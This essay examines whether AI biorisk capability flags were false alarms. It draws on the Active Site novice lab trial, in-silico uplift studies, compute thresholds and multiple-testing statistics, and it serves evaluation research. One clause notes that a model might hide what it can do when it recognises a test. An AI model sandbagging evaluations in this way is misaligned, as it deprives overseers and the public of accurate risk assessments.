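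Other tests were less alarming. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that o3 beat the average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions. But on 108 open-ended questions about errors in common laboratory protocols, every model tested, including o3, scored below the median expert's 42%. A company that used "better than experts" as its cutoff would have flagged o3 on the first test but not the second.

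Both were written tests. A novice who gets a correct answer still has to recognise it as correct and then carry it out by hand.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but the organisers gave them goals without instructions for reaching them. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group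 they came from.

The tasks used low-risk materials to stand in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues decided beforehand that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the rates for the individual tasks.

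| Measured share of participants who succeeded | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| **Core task: growing human cells** | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| **Core task: assembling DNA** | 16% | 18% |
| **Core task: producing a harmless virus** | 18% | 12% |
| **Warm-up: measuring small volumes** | 82% | 78% |
| **Extension: measuring RNA** | 10% | 7% |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the margin of error ranges from 0.24 to 2.62. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

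Most of the other results favoured the models. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It met that standard among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without. This subgroup result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tested several tasks in two sets of participants without adjusting for the number of comparisons. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

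To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% probability that the AI models helped at all. (The upper limit is the same as for the core tasks by coincidence.) But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it estimates the effect on a single task, which is less relevant to the threat than the effect on completing the whole sequence.

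### What the forecasters expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the result before they learned it: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI models. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated novices the most, at 30% and 40%.

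The forecasters were more clearly wrong about how many people would succeed than about how much the models would help in relative terms. Their median forecasts imply that models would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's margin of error. But only four of 77 people succeeded, which makes a true success rate above about 13% implausible, so the forecast of 27% was far too high.

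The same group estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, although o3 had already reached the level that experts in the earlier survey had associated with a 1.5% risk. This suggests that passing the virology test alarmed people less in practice than experts had predicted. But the two surveys had different participants and defined the disaster slightly differently, so the lower estimate doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

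After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. But their median forecast of the success rate with models was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

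### Large gains at the computer

Novices gained much more from AI models when all the work was on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts without models scored 22.2%.

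In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were about 3.4 times as accurate as those without. The paper says 4.16 times, but that figure is the odds ratio. In the Active Site trial, the odds ratio for completing the core tasks was 0.78. If the models had multiplied the odds by 4.16 there too, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have completed the tasks, instead of the four who did.

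The computer study also has limits. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without models. Using models brought no gain on a virology design problem for which the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, so the models may have helped on other tasks partly by finding information that novices would otherwise have missed. On most tests the best model working alone scored higher than novices who used models, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

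AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar gain in planning. Non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9. *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, on the news site Transformer, reported this as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 40% of people could write a feasible protocol without a model, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise that to 76%, which is less than double.

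Transformer also quotes AISI's finding from internal studies that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. This conflicts less with the Active Site trial than it might seem to, because more than half of the trial's internet-only group succeeded at growing cells. Success with a model therefore does not show that the model made the difference. AISI says it aims to publish more of its laboratory results, which would be much more informative with a comparison group.

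### Bad hands or bad advice

The gap between computer and laboratory results has two obvious explanations. Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, which a chatbot can't easily pass on. Or the models may have given bad advice. Better models could quickly fix the bad advice but would do little about the missing tacit knowledge.

The DNA assembly task at first seemed to support the tacit knowledge explanation. Participants had to choose the right fragments from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then join them in the laboratory. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 requested the correct ones, according to the original analysis. Only 12 completed the task, so most failures seemed to have happened in the laboratory.

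Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, checked the participants' notebooks and reached a different conclusion in November 2026. Many participants had requested several fragments, including the correct ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong fragments, and four more used the right fragments with the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Since 12 of them did, the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% from the original count.

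The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful at the bench. The reanalysis shows that hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, but it covered only the group with AI models, so it can't show whether the internet-only group made fewer of these mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors and handle badly written prompts better.

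If newer models had given all 60 people the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had still succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have assembled the DNA, twice as many as did. But only 18% of the group produced the virus, another core task. Without better help on that task, correct advice about DNA could have raised the share who completed all three core tasks from 5% to at most 18%.

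Some scientists at SecureBio think tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since 55% of novices with only the internet learned to grow human cells. But only 12% of them produced a virus, so many of the skills were not easy to learn in eight weeks.

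### Was it a false alarm?

The answer depends on how much help a model must give to cross the threshold. OpenAI's definition requires "meaningful" help to people with basic technical training but gives no number, so the next table covers several levels of help. Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with models. The chance of exactly that split is 25% if the models made no difference and 10.5% if they doubled the odds of finishing. The likelihood ratio for a doubling versus no difference is therefore 10.5 / 25, or 0.42, which counts against a doubling.

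| Calculated from the trial's counts: assumed effect of the models on the odds of finishing | Chance that four of the nine finishers had models | Likelihood ratio, compared with no effect | Probability of this effect, from an invented 30% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 25% | 1 | – |
| **Doubled** | 10.5% | 0.42 | 15% |
| **Tripled** | 4.1% | 0.16 | 6.5% |
| **Multiplied by five** | 0.9% | 0.03 | 1.4% |

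The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling. Hong and colleagues reached a similar view. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. At the observed success rate, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

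On this evidence, the flags were probably false alarms if crossing the threshold means at least tripling a typical novice's chances in the laboratory. If a smaller boost is enough, the trial can't show whether they were false alarms. The results for individual tasks make a modest benefit more likely than it appears from the table alone.

The trial may have understated the danger for two reasons. First, METR notes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help show what went wrong. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so it isn't clear that better use would have changed much. Second, the participants were complete novices, and people with some training might gain more because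 they can tell good advice from bad.

In other ways the tasks were easier than making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, participants could attempt each task separately, and the virus was simpler to make than influenza. Even a strong positive result would therefore not have proved that a novice with AI help could complete a real attack.

If Opus 4 lacked the capability, the flag on it was a false alarm, even if a later model has the capability. Otherwise any flag would eventually become correct as long as models kept improving. There was still a good case for acting early, because newer models give better advice and a company that had waited for proof might have had no safeguards ready.

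A flag that includes a safety buffer means only that the model is within a certain distance of the threshold. Researchers could test this by repeating the trial with later models, but apparently nobody had published such a repeat by early December 2026, so it is still unknown whether the flags were early but correct. The reanalysis makes it more plausible that they were, but it shows only that newer models give better answers, and good answers did not guarantee success in the laboratory in 2025.

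### When the reference standard is wrong

If researchers use a trial like this as a reference standard, its errors affect their estimates of how good an evaluation is. Suppose the reference standard finds that some models have the capability. Let *v* be the share of those that really do. The evaluation should flag the real ones at its true sensitivity and the others at its false alarm rate, so researchers will measure

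Apparent sensitivity = *v* × sensitivity + (1 − *v*) × false alarm rate

Similarly, if *w* is the share of models that really lack the capability among those the reference standard clears,

Apparent specificity = *w* × specificity + (1 − *w*) × (1 − sensitivity)

Both formulas assume that the evaluation and the reference standard make their mistakes independently.

In an invented example, an evaluation with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is checked against a reference trial with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The 50% lies between the Active Site trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and its chance of detecting a tripling. If 300 of 1,000 models have the capability, the trial correctly identifies 150 of them and wrongly adds 35 harmless ones. The evaluation flags about 139 of these 185, so its sensitivity appears to be 75% instead of 90%.

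| Illustration: true prevalence | Apparent sensitivity (really 90%) | Apparent specificity (really 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 17% | 90% |
| **10%** | 52% | 86% |
| **30%** | 75% | 75% |
| **90%** | 89% | 24% |

When the capability is rare, most of the models that the trial identifies as dangerous are harmless, so researchers count the evaluation's correct decisions not to flag them as missed detections. Correct flags are counted as false alarms when the capability is common, because most of the models that the trial clears are then dangerous. At a prevalence of 30%, even a perfect evaluation would appear to have a sensitivity of only 81% and a specificity of 82%. A developer that replaced this perfect evaluation with one that agreed more closely with the trial would make its screening worse.

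Shared mistakes have the opposite effect. If an evaluation and a reference standard both mistake the same 70 harmless models for dangerous ones, and both miss the same 30 dangerous models, they agree on every model and the evaluation appears perfect. Using the computer study to check benchmark scores could cause this problem, because its tasks came from benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The study shows that novices can use a model to answer such questions, but a model that is good at the questions and useless in the laboratory would do well on both the study and the benchmarks.

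A reference standard can also go out of date. In another invented example, 60 of 100 new models have a dangerous capability that their predecessors lacked. An evaluation with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 54 of them, plus four of the 40 harmless models. If researchers rely on last year's trial and label all 100 models harmless, they will count 58 false alarms and put the specificity at 42%. They will be unable to estimate sensitivity, because they will have labelled no models dangerous. The Active Site trial tested models from the summer of 2025, and METR counted four new frontier models released during the trial.

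### What one case can show about an evaluation

Knowing for certain whether the 2025 flags were correct would still reveal very little about the accuracy of the evaluations behind them. If Opus 4 lacked the capability, Anthropic's evaluation process wrongly flagged one harmless model out of one. At the usual 5% significance level, that result is consistent with any specificity up to 95% and gives no information about sensitivity. If Opus 4 had the capability, the process caught one dangerous model out of one, which is consistent with any sensitivity above 5% and gives no information about specificity.

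The trial can't isolate the effect of Opus 4 because participants could switch between models. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text they received, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. The available models included Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had not flagged, and GPT-5, which became available partway through the trial, but not ChatGPT agent. The lack of a large effect is some evidence against a large benefit from any model that people used heavily, but if the group with models had done much better, the trial could not have shown which model was responsible.

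Active Site chose models that had done well on biology benchmarks, and no group used only models that companies had cleared. The trial could therefore cast doubt on a flag, but it could not reveal a dangerous capability that screening had missed in a cleared model. To estimate the rates of false alarms and missed detections, researchers would need separate results for many models, including some that companies had cleared.

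## Testing in stages and testing repeatedly

A laboratory trial for every new model would take too long and cost too much. Evaluators therefore often give every model a quick, cheap test first and run the laboratory trial only on models that the first test flags. Epidemiologists call this serial testing.

### Two tests in a row

In the invented example, the cheap test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags nine of the ten dangerous models and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Those 108 models then go through an expensive test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the cheap test's. A model gets extra safeguards only if both tests flag it. On average, the expensive test flags 8.1 of the nine dangerous models and 9.9 of the 99 harmless ones, so the positive predictive value rises from 8.3% to 8.1 / 18, or 45%.

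The cheap test raises the prevalence from 1% to 8.3% among the remaining models, which are the ones that go on to the expensive test. Each flag multiplies the odds that a model has the capability by 9, so two flags raise them from 1:99 to 81:99.

Testing in stages can miss a dangerous model at either stage, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%, and the risk that a model with a clean result is dangerous rises from 0.11% to 0.19%. But it costs less than giving both tests to every model. If the expensive test costs 20 times as much as the cheap one, testing 1,000 models in stages costs as much as 3,160 cheap tests, while giving both tests to all of them costs as much as 21,000.

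A company could instead add safeguards if either test flags a model. It would then catch 99% of the dangerous models, but it would also flag 19% of the harmless ones, and only 5% of the flagged models would be dangerous. Which rule is better depends on the loss ratio. When the tests disagree, their likelihood ratios of 9 and one ninth cancel out, so the probability that the model is dangerous returns to the prior of 1%. At a loss ratio of 99, the action point is also 1%, so the two rules are equally good. The company should act on either flag if the ratio is higher than 99, and wait for both if it is lower.

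### When the tests share their mistakes

These results depend on the tests making errors independently. If their errors are fully correlated, the expensive second test adds no information, because it flags the same nine dangerous models and the same 99 harmless ones as the first. The positive predictive value stays at 8.3% and the sensitivity at 90%.

Real tests are probably somewhere in between. If each test flags a share *s* of a group of models, and the correlation between their results within that group is *r*, then

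Share flagged by both = *s*² + *r* × *s* × (1 − *s*)

The next table applies the formula separately to the dangerous models, with *s* at 90%, and to the harmless ones, with *s* at 10%.

| Illustration: 1,000 models, 1% prevalence, both tests must flag | Sensitivity | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation 0** | 81% | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| **Correlation 0.1** | 82% | 8.2 | 18.8 | 30% |
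| **Correlation 0.5** | 86% | 8.6 | 54.5 | 14% |
| **Correlation 1** | 90% | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the false alarms, because the expensive test wrongly flags 19% of the harmless models that the cheap test wrongly flagged, instead of 10%.

Biology benchmarks share several weaknesses that could make their errors correlated. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* mentions answers that leak into training data, and models that learn to spot patterns in tests. A model that knows textbook biology but can't coach anyone through an experiment could also pass several written tests. Weak elicitation, or a model that hides what it can do when it recognises a test, could cause several tests to miss the same capability.

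Luca Righetti, who helped to run the Active Site trial, writes on METR's website that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across fields. The benchmarks may share errors, but scores would also rise together if better models really were more dangerous. Checking for shared errors requires measuring the correlation separately among harmless models and among dangerous ones, which nobody can do without knowing which models are which.

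The safest follow-up is a test that would go wrong for different reasons than the first. OpenAI's second set of hacking tasks for Astra was such a test. If a multiple-choice test about viruses flags a model, an experiment in which people have to carry out the model's advice would do more to confirm the flag than another multiple-choice test would.

### Computing power as a first filter

The easiest way to screen a model is to check how much compute was used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches the most advanced models, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, still contains that number, although the EU amended other parts of the Act this year. The developer of a model above this threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate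 the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October.

American states set the compute threshold ten times higher. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York will use the same compute threshold from January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

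Critics of the European threshold mostly complain about false alarms. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, found that the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommended 10²⁶ to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above the current threshold includes GPT-4, from 2023, and three video generators, which are unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

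The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP will keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306. Raising the threshold tenfold would help for only a few years, since Epoch AI expects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that it had not committed to doing so by April 2026. In the meantime, a developer can argue that its model is a false alarm. The developer bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and Erben and colleagues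 point out that the case is hard to make before the model exists.

Compute thresholds also miss some capable models. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini fell below 10²⁵ FLOP because they were small, although all three were reasoning models. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original bill covered distilled models but the final version does not. The final version does close another gap. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original bill counted a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the computing also cost more than $100 million. Falling prices would therefore have left larger and larger models uncovered.

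The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This could correct some misses. However, the Commission gave lower priority to writing the criteria for designation in February 2026, according to an internal document described by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

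Erben and colleagues describe a reason to lower the threshold, which is that better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and a reason to raise it, which is that regulators can examine only so many models. One of their options is to set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as a tenth. This would work for a capability that only the leading models have. As the capability spread to smaller models, a rising threshold would miss more of them, and Erben and colleagues would rely mainly on other rules for those.

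A first filter needs high sensitivity above all, because nobody will look again at the models it clears. Its false alarms do little harm if they lead only to another cheap test. This favors a low compute threshold followed by a round of benchmarks. But crossing the European threshold triggers a whole set of legal duties at once, so false alarms from a low threshold would place a heavy burden on developers. Using one threshold for further testing and a stricter one for the full duties would remove much of the conflict between high sensitivity and that burden.

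### From benchmarks to trials

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers behind the leaders, comes closer to that arrangement. The developer measures general skill with standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and runs cheap benchmarks on biology, hacking and AI research. A model moves on to a full evaluation if it reaches any one of the template's low cutoffs, or if its developer trained it specially on biological or chemical data. Requiring only one such result keeps sensitivity high in the first stage, where it matters most.

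The full evaluation can include an uplift study in which people without technical expertise attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. The developer repeats the evaluation when a new model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months.

The next table follows 10,000 invented models through a sequence like this. The benchmarks have a higher false alarm rate than the other stages because the harmless models that reach them are more skilled than average.

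| Illustration: stage | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Dangerous models left | Harmless models left | Prevalence among models left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before testing** | – | – | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| **Compute or general skill** | 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| **Benchmarks** | 90% | 20% | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| **Uplift study** | 80% | 5% | 68 | 5 | 93% |

By the end, 93% of the flagged models are dangerous, but the tests have missed 32 of the 100 dangerous models, 17 of them at the last stage. If a clean result at any stage ends the process, the sequence can't be more sensitive than its least sensitive stage.

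This is a problem when the last stage is a small trial. The Active Site trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' odds of success. If doubling the odds made a model dangerous, and only a statistically significant result could confirm a flag, the screening would wrongly clear at least 64% of dangerous models.

A better rule is to update the odds of danger using the trial's result, without letting a negative result automatically override the flag. In the original example, a flag from the benchmarks raises the probability of danger from 1% to 8.3%. A negative trial result lowers it only to 5.8%, because with 36% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate, a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.64 / 0.95, or 0.67. At a loss ratio of 99, the company should keep the safeguards.

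### A hierarchy of evidence

SecureBio ranks the evidence about biological risk in four tiers. The lowest tier is theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from the obstacles that past attackers faced. These arguments take few resources to produce and persuaded many people to start working on the problem, but they don't convince sceptics. The second tier is tests run on a computer, from multiple-choice questions to simulated research projects. The third is uplift studies in real laboratories, and the highest is actual attacks and near misses.

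Each step up gives more convincing evidence but is slower or more expensive, and the top step, an actual attack, would be disastrous. Even an attack might not be conclusive. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed without AI, so investigators would struggle to prove that a model had made the difference.

SecureBio compares computer tests to the laboratory experiments done before a drug's clinical trials. The tests are a compromise between cost and realism, and they are most useful for ruling a capability out. SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in defending them, but it is candid about their faults. It also warns that readers may take a negative result from a poorly designed trial as proof that there is no risk.

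Trials do not always cost much more than benchmarks. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. SecureBio gives a wider gap, with a benchmark costing tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large enough trial costing millions.

Righetti argues that benchmarks are also less cost-effective than they appear because models beat most of them within months. SecureBio replies that a benchmark typically lasts a few generations of models, and that running it on a new model costs a fraction of what it cost to develop. The Active Site trial would have needed roughly 640 participants to detect a doubling reliably. A trial of that size would have cost nearly $8 million if every expense had grown in proportion, though the cost of some work, such as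 designing the tasks, would have stayed the same.

### Trials twice a year

Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year. Righetti therefore proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year at first. Each trial would cover several models and test how well the benchmarks predict what people can do in a laboratory. Companies would keep running the benchmarks on every release in between. According to Righetti, the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well, and companies could share the cost.

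Adding another model to a trial is easy once the participants have been recruited, but dividing the same number of people among more models makes each comparison weaker. Organisers would have to choose between testing more models and testing each one well.

A trial's results may be out of date by the time they are published. This matters most when the trial finds no effect, because the next model may still have one. If a trial finds that a model helps novices, its more capable successors probably help them too, as a reader commented under SecureBio's essay, and the question becomes whether the safeguards work.

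Benchmarks could help researchers apply a trial's findings to later models. SecureBio suggests looking for "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood measurements that researchers use to predict whether a vaccine will protect people. Researchers would search the trial's records for points where a model's advice misled participants, and write test questions about them. If a new model answered those questions correctly, it would probably have helped the participants more. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the DNA assembly task was a step in this direction.

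Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a statistical version. They measure uplift as people's performance with a model divided by their performance without it, and would predict it from a weighted sum of benchmark scores:

Predicted uplift = *β*₁ × score 1 + *β*₂ × score 2 + … + *β*ₙ × score *n*

Researchers would estimate the weights from past trials, then run new trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeded a preset limit.

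The difficulty is a lack of data, since two trials a year with three models each would produce only 18 results in three years. If the benchmark scores rise and fall together, those results can't show which benchmarks should get the weight. The formula would also be least reliable for a model that scored higher than any in the past trials, which is the kind of model a company most needs to assess.

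Righetti also acknowledges that waiting up to six months for the next trial is tolerable only if a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. The proposal therefore doesn't suit models whose weights will be public.

### False alarms over many tests

A developer that tests ten models a year for four capabilities runs forty tests. If none of the models has any of the capabilities, and each test independently has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, and the expected number is two.

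The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall false alarm rate by the number of tests. If the overall rate is 5% and there are forty tests, each test is allowed a rate of 5% / 40, or 0.125%. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

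A lower false alarm rate requires a higher cutoff, which misses more dangerous models. In the illustration with two bell curves, a 5% false alarm rate requires a cutoff of 1.64, which catches 64% of dangerous models, while the corrected rate requires a cutoff of 3.02, which catches 15%. The next table compares these two options with a third, in which evaluators keep the 5% rate but give every flagged model another independent test.

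| Illustration: 1,000 tests, capability present in ten | Sensitivity | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance of any false alarm in 40 tests of harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction** | 64% | 6.4 | 49.5 | 87% |
| **Bonferroni correction for 40 tests** | 15% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.9% |
| **Retest every flag once** | 41% | 4.1 | 2.5 | 9.5% |

The correction prevents about 48 false alarms but adds about five missed detections, so it is better than no correction only if a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. Retesting catches nearly three times as many dangerous models as the correction, with only one more false alarm. Ignoring the cost of the extra tests, retesting is better than acting on every flag if a miss is up to about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, acting on every flag is better, despite the additional false alarms.

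Vaccaro and colleagues also conclude that strict corrections can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report results both with and without them. They want uplift studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold improvement, but a study designed to detect that could easily miss a model that doubled people's chances of success.

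Whether to correct for the number of tests depends on the question. If a company wants to announce that AI models have acquired a new dangerous capability, it should allow for how many tests it ran. If it is deciding about one model, the other 39 results are mostly irrelevant, just as a woman's mammogram doesn't become less convincing because the clinic saw more patients that day.

Bonferroni also overcorrects when tests repeat each other. If the forty tests were five groups of eight, and the tests in each group always agreed, the chance of a false alarm would be 23% rather than 87%. Dividing the significance threshold by five would then be enough, and the evaluation would catch 37% of dangerous models instead of 15%.

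The correction has the opposite effect in the framework of Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who apply it to claims that several capabilities are absent. Their tests start by assuming that a capability is present, so the error they limit is a missed detection. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 straight failures for one capability, but 666 for each of forty capabilities with the Bonferroni correction. The correction therefore requires more testing or leaves more harmless models without a clean result.

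As with sequential testing, evaluators who retest models have to set the stopping rule beforehand. If a test has 90% sensitivity and its errors are independent, a dangerous model has a 41% chance of at least one clean result in five attempts.
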